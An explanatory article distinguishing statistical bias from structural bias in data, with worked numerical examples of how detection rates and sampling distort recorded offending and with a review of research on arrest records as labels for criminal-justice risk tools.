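# Statistical and structural bias in data: how each arises, and what each does to measured outcomes

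## Two meanings of "biased data"

"Biased data" has two meanings in statistics and in the study of decisions about people, such as whom to arrest, lend to or hire. Statistical bias means that the data give an inaccurate picture of the world, because whoever gathered them reached an unrepresentative set of people or measured them badly. Structural bias means that the world the data describe is unjust. The data may be perfectly accurate, but anyone who bases decisions on them risks carrying the injustice forward. The two often occur together, and one can cause the other, but each takes different evidence to detect, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the other.

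Arrest records can have both kinds of bias. Police make an arrest only after they learn of a suspected crime and decide to act on it. The National Crime Victimization Survey, a large US government survey, asks people what crimes they have suffered, whether or not anyone told the police. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) uses the survey to estimate that 48% of violent victimizations and 30% of property victimizations were reported to police in 2024. The share ranged from 75% for motor vehicle theft to 24% for rape and sexual assault. Police records therefore undercount crime, and they undercount some crimes much more than others.

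Even if the files were complete, differences between groups could remain, because the conditions people live in affect how much crime they commit. Sampson, Morenoff and Raudenbush followed 2,974 young people in 180 Chicago neighborhoods between 1995 and 2002. The odds of committing violence were 85% higher for Black participants than for white ones. Adjusting for parents' marital status, how recently families had immigrated and neighborhood social conditions shrank that gap by over 60%, though this doesn't prove that these factors cause it. According to a long-standing theory, which Sampson (2018) reassesses, much of the racial disparity in violent crime comes from persistent disadvantages concentrated in African American communities, and the ultimate causes of crime are similar for Black and white people. If that is right, and if unjust arrangements produced the concentration, even a flawless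 record of violence would reflect the effects of those arrangements.

### Statistical bias and noise

The exact definition of statistical bias starts from the estimand, which is the quantity an analyst wants to find. The estimator is the procedure the analyst uses to work out a guess from data, and the estimate is the number that comes out. Cunningham, in a set of lecture slides, uses voter turnout as the example. The estimand is the true share of eligible voters who voted. The estimator is the share of people in a survey who voted. If 620 out of 1,000 did, the estimate is 0.62. Bias is then

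Bias = E[estimate] − true value

where E[estimate], the expected value, is the average of the estimates the analyst would get by repeating the whole procedure endlessly, with a fresh sample each time.

A survey can be biased because some people are more willing to answer it than others. Suppose true turnout is 55%, and 40% of voters answer a phone survey but only 30% of non-voters do. Of every 1,000 people called, 550 are voters and 450 are non-voters, so 220 voters and 135 non-voters answer. Voters then make up 220 of the 355 respondents, or 62%. The estimator overstates turnout by seven percentage points on average, even if every respondent tells the truth.

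Any single survey will also miss the average it would get over many repeats, because chance decides who picks up the phone. This error, called noise, pushes estimates up about as often as down and shrinks as the sample grows. With 1,000 respondents the typical chance error in this example is about 1.5 points, and with 100,000 it is about 0.15 points. The bias stays at seven points, so the larger survey's estimate is more precise but still about seven points off. The notes for DS100, a data science course at Berkeley, illustrate the difference with archery. Arrows in a tight cluster away from the center have high bias and little noise, while arrows scattered evenly around the center have little bias and a lot of noise.

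Nobody in the turnout example is prejudiced. NIST's *bias (statistical)*, an entry in a US government lexicon for forensic science, states explicitly that statistical bias can occur without any prejudice or discriminatory intent. Much of the confusion over "biased data" comes from reading the technical term as an accusation of prejudice.

Strictly speaking, statisticians do not call a dataset biased. The formula for bias needs an estimate and a true value, and a dataset by itself has neither. An arrest log is an excellent source for counting the people the county jail booked last year, but the same log is a misleading source for counting the people who committed crimes. A bank's files on its past borrowers can likewise give a good estimate of how often its borrowers default and a bad one of how often its applicants would, since the files hold no repayments by people the bank turned away.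 The phrase "biased sample" does have an official meaning, but NCEAS's *Biased Sample*, a glossary entry taken from a dictionary of statistical terms, defines it by the process that produced the sample. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2021) acknowledge the point in a footnote to *Algorithmic Fairness*, a review of research on fairness in prediction, where they explain that by bias in data they mean the bias that faulty data or a badly specified model can cause in estimated probabilities and fairness measures. "Biased data" is a convenient shorthand as long as one can say which question the data are biased for.

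### Sampling and measurement

Faulty data come about in two main ways. One is sampling bias, which arises when the people in the data do not represent the population that the conclusions will apply to. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of models that courts use before trial to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Developers build these models from the records of defendants whom judges released, because a person in jail cannot be rearrested, but courts apply the models to every defendant. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, describe ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labeled pictures that researchers use to train image-recognition software. About 45% of the pictures came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Software trained on the collection was significantly worse at recognizing a bridegroom, for instance,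 when the photograph came from India or Pakistan.

Measurement error is a gap between what the data record about a person and what is true of that person. It is usually hard to see without a second measurement, which the US victimization survey happened to provide in 2024. The government was introducing a redesigned questionnaire, and it randomly assigned about half the survey's households to the old version and half to the new one. Tapp and Coen, using the old questionnaire, put violent victimization at 23.3 per 1,000 people aged 12 or older. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports a 2024 rate of 28.7 from the new one. The robbery rate was 2.2 on both. Nearly all of the gap came from simple assault (14.4 against 18.8) and from rape and sexual assault (2.0 against 3.2), offenses for which answers may depend heavily on how the interviewer puts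 the question. Some of the difference could be noise, since each half-sample is smaller than the usual full one. But because the split was random, only chance or the questionnaire can explain the difference, and if the two questionnaires produce different rates on average, at least one of them must be measuring victimization with error.

When comparing groups, it matters most whether the error is the same for all of them. If a police force records exactly half of all offenses in every district, its figure for each district is badly wrong, but a district with twice the crime of its neighbor still shows twice the crime. If the force records half the offenses in one district and a quarter in another, it can produce a two-to-one gap between places with identical crime. Statisticians call error that differs by group "differential measurement error." Suresh and Guttag give the example of a company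 that counts workers' mistakes at several factories but monitors one more closely. That factory will show more mistakes even if its workers are just as good. Mitchell and colleagues describe a version in lending. Some measures of past loan repayment cover only loans from formal banks. Immigrant communities have historically done more of their borrowing informally, so these measures leave out loans that they did repay.

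Adding more data does not always correct bias. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with a hypothetical pair of colleagues. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and notices that it misses more of them in women. The data has too few examples of women who had heart attacks, and adding more improves the model. The other builds a model to pick job candidates from their resumes, and trains it to predict the ratings that human assessors gave to earlier candidates. It seldom picks women. Adding more women to the data changes nothing, because the ratings are the wrong measurement to train on, and the new women's ratings have the same slant as the old ones.

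### The perfect-measurement test

All of this concerns a mismatch between data and the world as it is. Mitchell and colleagues call this mismatch statistical bias and attribute it to unrepresentative sampling and measurement error. They distinguish it from societal bias, the gap that past injustice creates between the world as it is and the world as it should and could be.

Their example of societal bias without statistical bias is income. A lender could have complete and accurate income figures for every loan applicant, which by definition would have no statistical bias. But if employers systematically pay women less, the figures will reflect that gap, and a lender who relies on them may help perpetuate it.

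To tell the two apart in a harder case, Mitchell and colleagues propose a thought experiment: suppose we could measure crime perfectly. Would the data then be free of bias? In the statistical sense they would. In the moral sense they would not, because crime rates reflect unequal social structures, and because bias can enter the very definition of crime. (A perfect count of drug possession is still a count of something that legislators chose to punish.)

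The test works for any gap between groups. If the data included everyone who belongs in it and every entry were correct, the part of the gap that disappeared would have been statistical bias or noise, and the part that remained would be a real difference. Calling a real difference structural bias requires evidence about what produced it, of the kind Sampson and colleagues gathered in Chicago, and an argument that those causes are unjust. Young adults commit more crime than pensioners, for example, but hardly anybody thinks an injustice explains that difference.

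Since each bias can be present or absent, there are four possible cases.

| | Statistical bias | No statistical bias |
|---|---|---|
| Structural bias | An analyst uses arrests to measure offending. Unjust conditions in one district raise offending there, and heavier patrols mean that more of it ends in arrest. | A lender has complete, accurate income figures, in a place where employers systematically pay women less. |
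| No structural bias | Workers at two factories make equally few mistakes, but inspectors visit one factory more often and so record more mistakes there. | Inspectors check both factories equally and record every mistake. One factory has more of them because its machines are older. |

In the top left case, the two biases may share a cause. Mitchell and colleagues note that societal bias can lead police to concentrate on people of color, which makes arrests a statistically biased measure of crime.

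The two biases can also have opposite effects on a measured gap. Suppose employers underpay women, and a wage survey fails to reach the worst-paid women, perhaps because they work for cash. The survey will show a smaller pay gap than the real one, even though both biases are present. So a small gap between groups doesn't prove that a dataset belongs in the bottom right corner of the table, and a large gap doesn't show which of the other three cells it belongs in.

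### Competing vocabularies

Researchers do not agree on names for these two meanings. "Structural bias" is the most confusing term because different researchers use it for nearly opposite ideas.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, define structural bias mathematically. They describe two spaces. The "construct space" holds the real traits a decision-maker would ideally use, such as an applicant's ability, and the "observed space" holds what is actually recorded, such as a test score. In each space, people who are alike are close together, but the process that turns traits into records can distort those distances. They treat random distortion as noise, which may make decisions worse for everyone and which ordinary statistical techniques can handle. Structural bias is distortion that depends on group. They measure how much the distances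 between whole groups change from the first space to the second, divide by how much the distances within groups change on average, and say that structural bias exists when the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold. As an example, they cite research which found that verbal questions on the SAT, the American college admissions test, functioned differently for African American students, which made the scores a questionable measure of those students' ability. The definition also allows for real differences between groups, which the distortion can widen.

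Structural bias, as Friedler and colleagues define it, is differential measurement error. By that definition, accurate income figures have no structural bias if income is the trait the lender wants to know. Other authors reserve the term for cases like this one, where the difference between groups is real and its causes are unjust.

The two usages are closely related, because whether a bias counts as structural or statistical depends largely on what one puts in the construct space. Friedler and colleagues consider a college that could admit students on their achievements when they apply, on the potential they were born with, or on the abilities they would have had if all social classes had grown up on equal terms. An exam score can accurately record what an applicant has learned by eighteen but misstate what the same applicant would have learned at a better school. A structural bias when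 the estimand is current achievement therefore becomes a statistical bias when the estimand is ability under equal conditions. An analyst can always redefine the estimand this way, but nobody can observe how students would have done in the fairer world. The size of the error therefore has to come from assumptions, often the assumption (partly a moral one) that the groups would have been the same.

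Another common term is "preexisting bias", which Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum used in a 1996 classification of bias in computer systems. The entry on algorithmic bias in the OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, summarizes it as bias rooted in social institutions and practices, in contrast to bias that comes from technical constraints or emerges when people use a system. The term describes where a bias started, not whether the data are accurate. It could cover both false ratings caused by a manager's prejudice and an unjust pay gap in a correct payroll.

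Suresh and Guttag's "historical bias" is narrower. It can arise even when sampling and measurement are flawless, because a model that accurately reflects the present or past world may still do harm. They suggest that preexisting bias may correspond to it when that term describes social stereotypes that appear in datasets. Their example is software that learns the meanings of words from large collections of text and comes to associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men. The definition nearly restates the perfect-measurement test, so historical bias is the closest term to Mitchell and colleagues' societal bias. However, Suresh and Guttag define it by the harm a model does, whereas an unjust pay gap is in the payroll before anyone builds a model.

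Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, argue that bias in the most neutral sense is systematic deviation from some standard, so to keep these terms straight one should always ask which standard the speaker has in mind. They call a model statistically biased if its predictions depart from the data its developers trained it on. A model that reproduced faulty arrest records would be unbiased by that standard, but biased if the standard were the true rate of offending. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions in the field use a standard that suits the decision-maker, and in effect treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. According to the OECS entry, some critics reject the term "algorithmic bias" altogether because they think it is so abstract that it makes racism or misogyny sound like an accidental malfunction.

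From here on, statistical bias means a systematic gap between an estimate's average and the true value of its estimand. Structural bias means unjust group differences that social arrangements produce and that carry over into data, even when the data are accurate. This matches what Mitchell and colleagues call societal bias and is close to historical bias. Friedler and colleagues use "structural bias" for measurement error that differs by group, which counts here as statistical bias. The drawback of this definition of structural bias is that it depends on a judgment about what is unjust, so two analysts can agree on every number in a dataset, and on what caused the differences in it, and still disagree about whether it contains structural bias.

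## How both biases enter a recorded outcome: a worked example

A small model with invented numbers can show where each bias enters a dataset and how much it adds to a measured gap. In the model, social conditions such as schooling, work and housing affect how many people in a group commit an offense in a given year, which is the true outcome. Police record some of those people and miss the rest. An analyst then studies a sample of the population and its records.

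Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, describe a similar chain for hiring. Schools, family income and connections turn innate potential into realized abilities, which CVs and interviews then capture more or less well. They call the inequalities that arise between potential and ability "life's bias" and distinguish them from measurement bias, which arises when someone assesses the applicants. Friedler and colleagues had combined potential and ability in one construct space, which makes it hard to tell at what stage a gap between groups appeared. In the model of offending, structural bias enters where social conditions shape the true outcome, and statistical bias enters at recording and sampling.

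### The recorded-rate formula

Let r be the share of a group that offends, d the chance that police record a person who offended, and f the chance that they record a person who did not. Then

recorded rate = r × d + (1 − r) × f

The first term is the offenders whom police detect, and the second is false records. Epidemiologists use the same formula for diagnoses. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* (Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a disease that 10% of people have and a test that detects 70% of cases but also flags 10% of healthy people. The recorded rate is 7% plus 9%, or 16%. If 25% of people have the disease, the same test gives a rate of exactly 25%, because the number of wrong diagnoses happens to equal the number of missed ones. The total is correct even though many individual records are wrong.

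In general, the bias in a recorded rate is the false records minus the missed cases, or (1 − r) × f − r × (1 − d). *Potential for Bias in Prevalence Estimates*, a review of COVID-19 antibody studies, sets out this relationship.

To keep the example simple, suppose police never record an innocent person, so f is zero. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, make the same assumption about conditions that doctors often miss, such as intimate partner violence, where they put the chance of diagnosis at only about 25%. The recorded rate is then just r × d, and a comparison of two groups of any size splits into two factors:

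recorded ratio = true ratio × detection ratio

Ignoring false records is riskiest when the outcome is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains how Pinterest uses an AI model to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is 0.1% and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, about half of its flags are mistakes. The outcome in the example below is a hundred times more common, so false records would distort it less.

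### Two groups of 10,000

Groups A and B have 10,000 people each. Under A's social conditions, 1,000 people in each group would offend. B lives under harsher conditions, so 1,200 of its people offend. Police also patrol B more heavily, so they record 50% of B's offenders and 30% of A's.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1.2 |
| Chance of detection | 30% | 50% | 1.67 |
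| Recorded offenders | 300 | 600 | 2.0 |

People in B offend 1.2 times as often as people in A, but their recorded rate is twice as high because their offences are 1.67 times as likely to be detected (1.2 × 1.67 = 2.0). An analyst who treats the recorded rates as the actual rates will conclude that people in B offend twice as often.

The records understate offending in both groups. A's recorded rate is 3% when the true rate is 10%, and B's is 6% when the true rate is 12%. Police miss 700 offenders in A and 600 in B. B's recorded rate is therefore twice A's, while its true rate is 1.2 times A's, so records can exaggerate a gap between groups even when they contain no false accusations.

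The ratio splits exactly into two factors, but the 300 extra records in B split into three parts. B's additional offenders would produce 60 extra records at A's detection rate, and B's heavier patrols would produce 200 with A's number of offenders. The other 40 exist only because B has both more offenders and more patrols. The percentage of the gap attributed to policing therefore depends on how the analyst assigns those 40.

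If police also wrongly recorded 1% of the non-offenders in each group, the totals would be 390 and 688, and the ratio would fall to 1.76. Adding about 90 false records to each group moves the ratio closer to 1.

The analyst sees only the bottom row of the table, which many combinations of offender numbers and detection rates could have produced. A could have 1,000 offenders and B 2,000, with 30% detection in both. A could even have more offenders than B, with 1,500 at 20% detection against 1,000 at 60%. Shanmugam and Pierson explain that without further assumptions, nobody can tell from the records whether a condition is rare or under-recorded.

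With a good outside estimate of the detection rate, we can estimate the actual number of events from the recorded number. *Surveying Residential Burglaries* (2012) gives the example of a town whose police recorded 1,000 burglaries in 2009. Nationally, victims reported 57.3% of burglaries to police that year. Dividing 1,000 by 0.573 gives about 1,745 actual burglaries, if the town's victims reported at the national rate.

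VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, prove a limit on how much unequal recording can explain. If groups A and B offend equally, a recorded ratio of 2.0 would require police to be at least twice as likely to record an offender in B as in A, or at least twice as likely to record an innocent person in B as in A. An analyst who is confident that neither is true can conclude that the groups really do differ in offending, without knowing either detection rate.

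### Changing one step at a time

| What changes | Recorded in A | Recorded in B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 600 | 2.0 |
| Ten times as many people in each group | 3,000 | 6,000 | 2.0 |
| Equal detection (30% in both groups) | 300 | 360 | 1.2 |
| Equal social conditions | 300 | 500 | 1.67 |
| Equal detection and equal conditions | 300 | 300 | 1.0 |

Ten times as much data leaves the ratio at 2.0 but makes the analyst more confident in it. Analysts usually report a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance. With 500 people in each group, and 15 and 30 of them on record, the interval would run from about 1.1 to 3.7, which includes the true ratio of 1.2. With 10,000 in each group it runs from 1.75 to 2.29, and with 100,000 from 1.92 to 2.09, so neither interval includes the true ratio. As with the turnout survey, more data reduces the noise but not the bias. *Who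 Is the Regression About?* (2026) makes the same point about data labeled by language models.

Equal detection brings the ratio down to the true 1.2, whether police record 30% of offenders in both groups or 50%. This holds when there are almost no false records, as Goldstein and colleagues note for diagnoses. The counts are still far too low, which would matter to a city deciding how many places a rehabilitation program needs. Equal detection also does not change the conditions that led 200 more people in B to offend.

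If social conditions were equal but the patrols stayed the same, the recorded ratio would be 1.67, even though the two groups would offend at exactly the same rate. If a government improved B's schools and housing but didn't change its policing, B would still look much more criminal than A in its records.

### Drawing a sample

So far the analyst has had records for everyone. Suppose she instead draws 10% of each group at random. On average she gets 30 people with a record out of 1,000 in A and 60 out of 1,000 in B. The ratio still comes out around 2.0, but the confidence interval widens to roughly 1.3 to 3.1. Much the same happens if she randomly draws only 200 people from B, since about 12 of them, still 6%, will have a record.

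A skewed sample changes the ratio itself. Suppose the analyst recruits partly through a probation office in B's district, and so reaches 20% of the people in B who have a record but 10% of everybody else. Her sample from B has 120 people with a record out of 1,060, or 11.3%, and the ratio rises to 3.8. The skew can also lower the ratio. If many of the recorded people in B are in jail or have moved, and she reaches only 5% of them, her sample has 30 people with a record out of 970. The ratio is then 1.03, and the gap almost disappears even though offending and policing have not changed.

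Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, draws this distinction in a model for generating artificial data with known biases. Selecting the wrong people from a group can create a disparity, while having too few people from the group, if their absence is random, can only worsen an existing one. In a related experiment, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, deliberately damaged the training data of prediction models and tested the models on undamaged data. Removing people from the disadvantaged group, in some runs all of them, did less to make the models discriminate than they had expected from the literature. Changing that group's favorable outcomes to unfavorable ones could do far more harm, especially when other variables in the data indicated group membership.

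The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out exactly how far a skewed sample misses:

error = ρ × √((1 − s) / s) × σ

Here, s is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the outcome varies from person to person, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between having the outcome and being in the sample. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero by design, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes, but other sampling methods do not. In the probation-office sample, ρ is only about 0.08, but that is enough to raise B's recorded rate from 6% to 11.3%.

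When the sample is a tiny share of the population, a much smaller correlation can seriously distort an estimate. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, applied Meng's formula to a survey of 60,000 American adults around the 2024 presidential election. Before weighting, the correlation between being in the survey and voting for Donald Trump averaged −0.0044 across the states. As a result, California's 4,035 respondents estimated Trump's share of the vote about as accurately as a random sample of 13 people would. Wyoming's 88 respondents were equivalent to a random sample of 17. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) describes the same problem in very large vaccination surveys, whose size led to overconfidence in wrong estimates.

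### Statistical errors with structural causes

The four steps show where a distortion enters the data, but not what caused it. The difference in detection between A and B is a measurement error, so it is a statistical bias. Its cause may still be structural, as in Mitchell and colleagues' example of racist policing. The cause can also be mundane. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people label data for AI, separates errors due to hard cases, labelers' lasting individual habits, and momentary lapses. If a few unusually diligent officers happened to work in B's district, their habits could raise detection there, and the records would look the same as if the cause were structural.

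One cause can also act at two steps. Suppose that past housing discrimination confined group B to a district with few jobs and heavy patrols. The shortage of jobs raises offending by a factor of 1.2, and the patrols raise detection by a factor of 1.67, which together produce a recorded gap of 2.0. If "structural" covers only real differences that come from unjust conditions, the structural part is the factor of 1.2. If it covers everything the discrimination caused, the structural part is the whole 2.0, including the measurement error. Both answers are reasonable, because "statistical" describes how a record relates to the truth and "structural" describes where a difference came from. The same part of a gap can therefore be both, and the two shares need not add up to 100%.

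This overlap also makes the biases hard to tell apart in practice. Baumann observes that historical bias, which is close to structural bias as defined here, is statistically not very different from measurement bias, because both produce a variable that depends on group membership. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which generates its test data from a version of the same model, merges the two biases wherever they affect the outcome to be predicted. They are mathematically equivalent there, and separate parameters would only distinguish their sources.

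The difference matters for what to do next, since better measurement would remove the factor of 1.67 but not the factor of 1.2. It also matters for judging prediction tools. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, found in two criminal justice datasets that even small biases in who gets arrested can cast doubt on conclusions about whether a tool is fair.

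### Why a true gap does not prove injustice

With perfect measurement, the example still has 1,000 offenders in A and 1,200 in B. Harsher conditions explain the difference only because the example was built that way. The same totals could arise under identical conditions if B had a larger share of young people. Suppose that in both groups 16% of people under 30 offend and 8% of older people do, and that a quarter of A and half of B are under 30. Group A then has 400 young offenders and 600 older ones, for a total of 1,000. Group B has 800 and 400, for a total of 1,200.

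Comparing people of the same age would expose this, since the gap would disappear within each age group. But injustice might still be involved. If B is younger because poor medical care kills many of its members before old age, the age difference itself results from an unjust arrangement, and adjusting for age would hide that.

Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, argue that a difference between groups does not by itself imply a bias or a disparity. They define a bias as an unjustified direct causal effect, and a disparity as any direct or indirect causal effect that includes a bias on its causal path. In one of their examples, the US court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the company required a high-school diploma that the work did not justify, and race affected who had one. In their terms, the company had a diploma bias, which produced a racial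 disparity in hiring.

Applied to offending, the argument requires that belonging to B leads to, for example, worse schools, and that worse schools lead to more offending. At least one of those effects must also be unjustified. Researchers can use data to test the causal claims but not, as Traag and Waltman point out, to determine whether an effect is justified. Hertweck and colleagues likewise don't assume that life's bias is always unjust. They use "unjust life's bias" for the kind that is, such as a gap in abilities that arises because people act on gender stereotypes.

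Some researchers doubt that race can be a cause, since nobody can change a person's race and observe the result. Traag and Waltman reply that one can still ask what would have happened if a person had been of another race, though they admit it is hard to say what else about the person should change too. In the worked example, it is easier to ask how many people in B would offend if they had A's schools, jobs and housing than to ask how many would offend if they belonged to A. If the answer is 1,000, those conditions account for the whole true gap, and if it is 1,100, they account for half. Researchers can try to estimate that number, for instance by following families who move. Whether B's conditions are unjust depends on how they came about and on what people owe one another.

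## Arrests as a measure of offending

The worked example used a single probability of detection for each group. In real policing, that probability depends on several steps, and groups can differ at any of them.

### From an offense to an arrest

Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, describe two ways in which police learn of an offense. Either a victim or witness reports it, or officers discover it themselves. Drug possession and drunk driving typically come to light the second way, since they seldom leave a victim who calls the police. Officers then have to identify a suspect. After that they may make an arrest, issue a fine or citation, or give an informal warning, which usually leaves no record. So

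chance of arrest = chance police learn of the offense × chance they identify a suspect × chance they make the arrest

Small differences in the three chances multiply, so if each is 20% higher for one group, an offense by one of its members is 1.73 times as likely to end in arrest (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2). Differences can also cancel out. If police learn of 25% more of a group's offenses but identify a 20% smaller share of the suspects, the chance of arrest doesn't change.

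Research has found group differences at each step. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) cite evidence that people generally report violent crimes more often when the victim is Black, though they may cooperate less with the investigation afterwards. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) cite two studies of patrols. Beckett and colleagues found that police in Seattle concentrated on certain areas, which led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. Cai and colleagues used mobile phone movements to estimate how much drivers speed, and found that ticketing still varied between neighborhoods after they adjusted for speeding. Officers' discretion also varies, with some places requiring an arrest when someone reports violence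 by a partner and others leaving the decision to the officer.

Police also arrest people who have committed no crime, which the worked example mostly ignored. Simon (2021), in *Race, Generation and Custodial Citizenship*, reviews a study by Weaver, Papachristos and Zanger-Tishler that compared offending with arrest in two generations. He highlights the remarkably high odds that Black youth in 1997 would be arrested without any involvement in crime. If such arrests are that common in one group, dividing the group's arrests by a detection rate will overstate its offending.

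### Why prediction tools use rearrest

Courts, prisons and probation services use risk assessment tools, which are formulas that turn a few facts about a person, such as age, current charges and criminal record, into a score. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 figure that more than 60% of Americans live in places where judges use them. A judge deciding whether to release someone wants to know whether that person will commit another crime, but nobody keeps a record of all the crimes people commit. Police and courts do keep dated records of each person's arrests, so developers train their tools to predict rearrest within a fixed period, often two years, and test them against rearrest as well. Most tools also use past arrests or convictions as an input, so the same distortion in arrest records can affect both the inputs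 and the outcome being predicted.

Label bias is a systematic difference between the recorded outcome and the true one. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applies the idea to COMPAS, a commercial tool at the center of a long dispute over racial fairness. The paper describes COMPAS as unbiased for rearrest but biased for reoffending, and attributes the problem to the human decision to use rearrest in place of reoffending.

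Label bias also weakens the tests meant to detect it. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) points out that evaluators often declare a tool objective because it gives the same score to any two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record. But if police catch one group more often, the same record reflects less offending in that group, and a biased tool will pass this test.

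### Estimating the offenses that police missed

Zilka and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters. They took court records from Harris County, Texas, for 1992 to 2012. Because the records identify individuals, the researchers could assemble each person's arrest history. For a random sample of 10,000 people, they calculated four scores that are in use. Two come from the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool. One of these predicts any new arrest, and the other predicts a new violent arrest. The remaining two are VPRAI, a pretrial tool from Virginia, and OGRS3, a British tool for predicting reconviction.

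They first compared Black and white people of the same sex, similar age and similar arrest record. Then they estimated how many offenses had never led to arrest. For each type of offense, and each group by age, sex and race, they divided the number of arrests by the arrest rate, as in the burglary example.

The arrest rates came from two national surveys. The National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which asks people about their own behavior and arrests, covered drug offenses and driving under the influence. The victimization survey covered violent, sexual and property offenses. The researchers assigned the missing offenses at random among people in each group, giving more to those with more arrests for the same type of crime. They then matched Black and white people again, this time on total offenses.

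| Score | Black–white gap, similar arrests | Black–white gap, similar estimated offenses |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.11 | 7.12 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.88 | 4.65 |
| OGRS3 | 0.54 | 4.47 |
| VPRAI | 2.76 | 10.72 |

The gaps are percentages of each score's range. The first score runs from 1 to 6, so its gap grew from about 0.06 of a point to 0.36. None of the tools uses race, so the small gaps in the first column must come from differences that the matching did not fully remove, such as exact age. The larger gaps in the second column arise because the tools count arrests, and a Black person and a white person with the same estimated number of offenses tend to have different numbers of arrests.

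However, the unobserved offenses are simulated, and the result depends on how they are assigned. The main estimates assign every missing offense to someone who already has an arrest record, although people whom police never arrested must have committed some of them. Zilka and colleagues also tried assigning smaller shares to people with records, down to 30%, and varied how much past arrests raised a person's chance of being assigned a missing offense. The size of the gap depended more on the tool than on these choices. Using national arrest rates for a single county is a more serious weakness. To test how local differences might affect the results, they multiplied the arrest rates for Black people by up to five, which roughly doubled the gaps. They did not try a smaller or reversed racial difference in arrest rates. The results for Hispanic people were unstable because the victimization survey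 had too few cases to estimate separate arrest rates for them.

### Violent crime and drug crime

For some violent crimes, the difference could well be reversed. Researchers had often treated arrests for violence as the fairest available measure of offending, partly because officers have less discretion over serious crimes. Fogliato and colleagues tested this assumption with about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one victim and one offender, and each person was either Black or white. The researchers calculated how often an incident led to an arrest.

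| Offense | White offenders | Black offenders | Ratio of Black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 0.53 |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 0.71 |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 0.75 |
| Murder | 73% | 67% | 0.92 |
| Rape | 27% | 25% | 0.93 |

White offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for every offense, by a wide margin for robbery and assault and a narrow one for murder and rape. If the same ratios held for all robberies, including unreported ones, arrest records would understate Black people's share of robberies.

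Much of the difference comes from where people live. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and 5% of those with a white offender, so the statewide arrest rates for the two groups differ by 20 percentage points. In most of the states, agencies with a larger share of Black offenders made arrests in a smaller share of cases.

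Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for a low arrest rate among Black offenders. Police may put less effort into less serious crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police, perhaps after years of heavy policing, may be less willing to help them. Agencies may also record incidents differently. If either of the first two explanations is right, the low arrest rate would result from unjust treatment, even though it makes Black offenders' recorded offending look lower.

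Fogliato and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of the offender's race by adjusting for the circumstances of the crime and the police agency. The difference in the odds of arrest almost vanished for assault, but for robbery the odds remained about 27% higher for white offenders. However, the estimates changed depending on which incidents were included, and the difference reversed direction for some offenses against Black victims. The researchers conclude that their model cannot support a causal claim about race.

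Drug crimes show the opposite pattern. In the survey data that Zilka and colleagues used, Black and Hispanic men who reported drug offenses or driving under the influence were more likely to have been arrested than white men who reported the same. Patrols matter more for these offenses because police usually have to find them on their own.

A tool that predicts any rearrest mixes the two patterns, and the direction of its label bias can depend on the mixture. Suppose groups A and B offend equally, and each commits 100 assaults that police know about. Police make an arrest for 57% of A's assaults and 43% of B's, the simple assault rates given above. They also make an arrest for 2% of A's drug offenses and 4% of B's (invented rates).

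| Drug offenses in each group | Arrests in A | Arrests in B | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 61 | 51 | 0.84 |
| 700 | 71 | 71 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 97 | 123 | 1.27 |

The total in the middle row is right only because two errors offset each other. An analyst who looked at assaults or drug offenses alone would still find a false difference.

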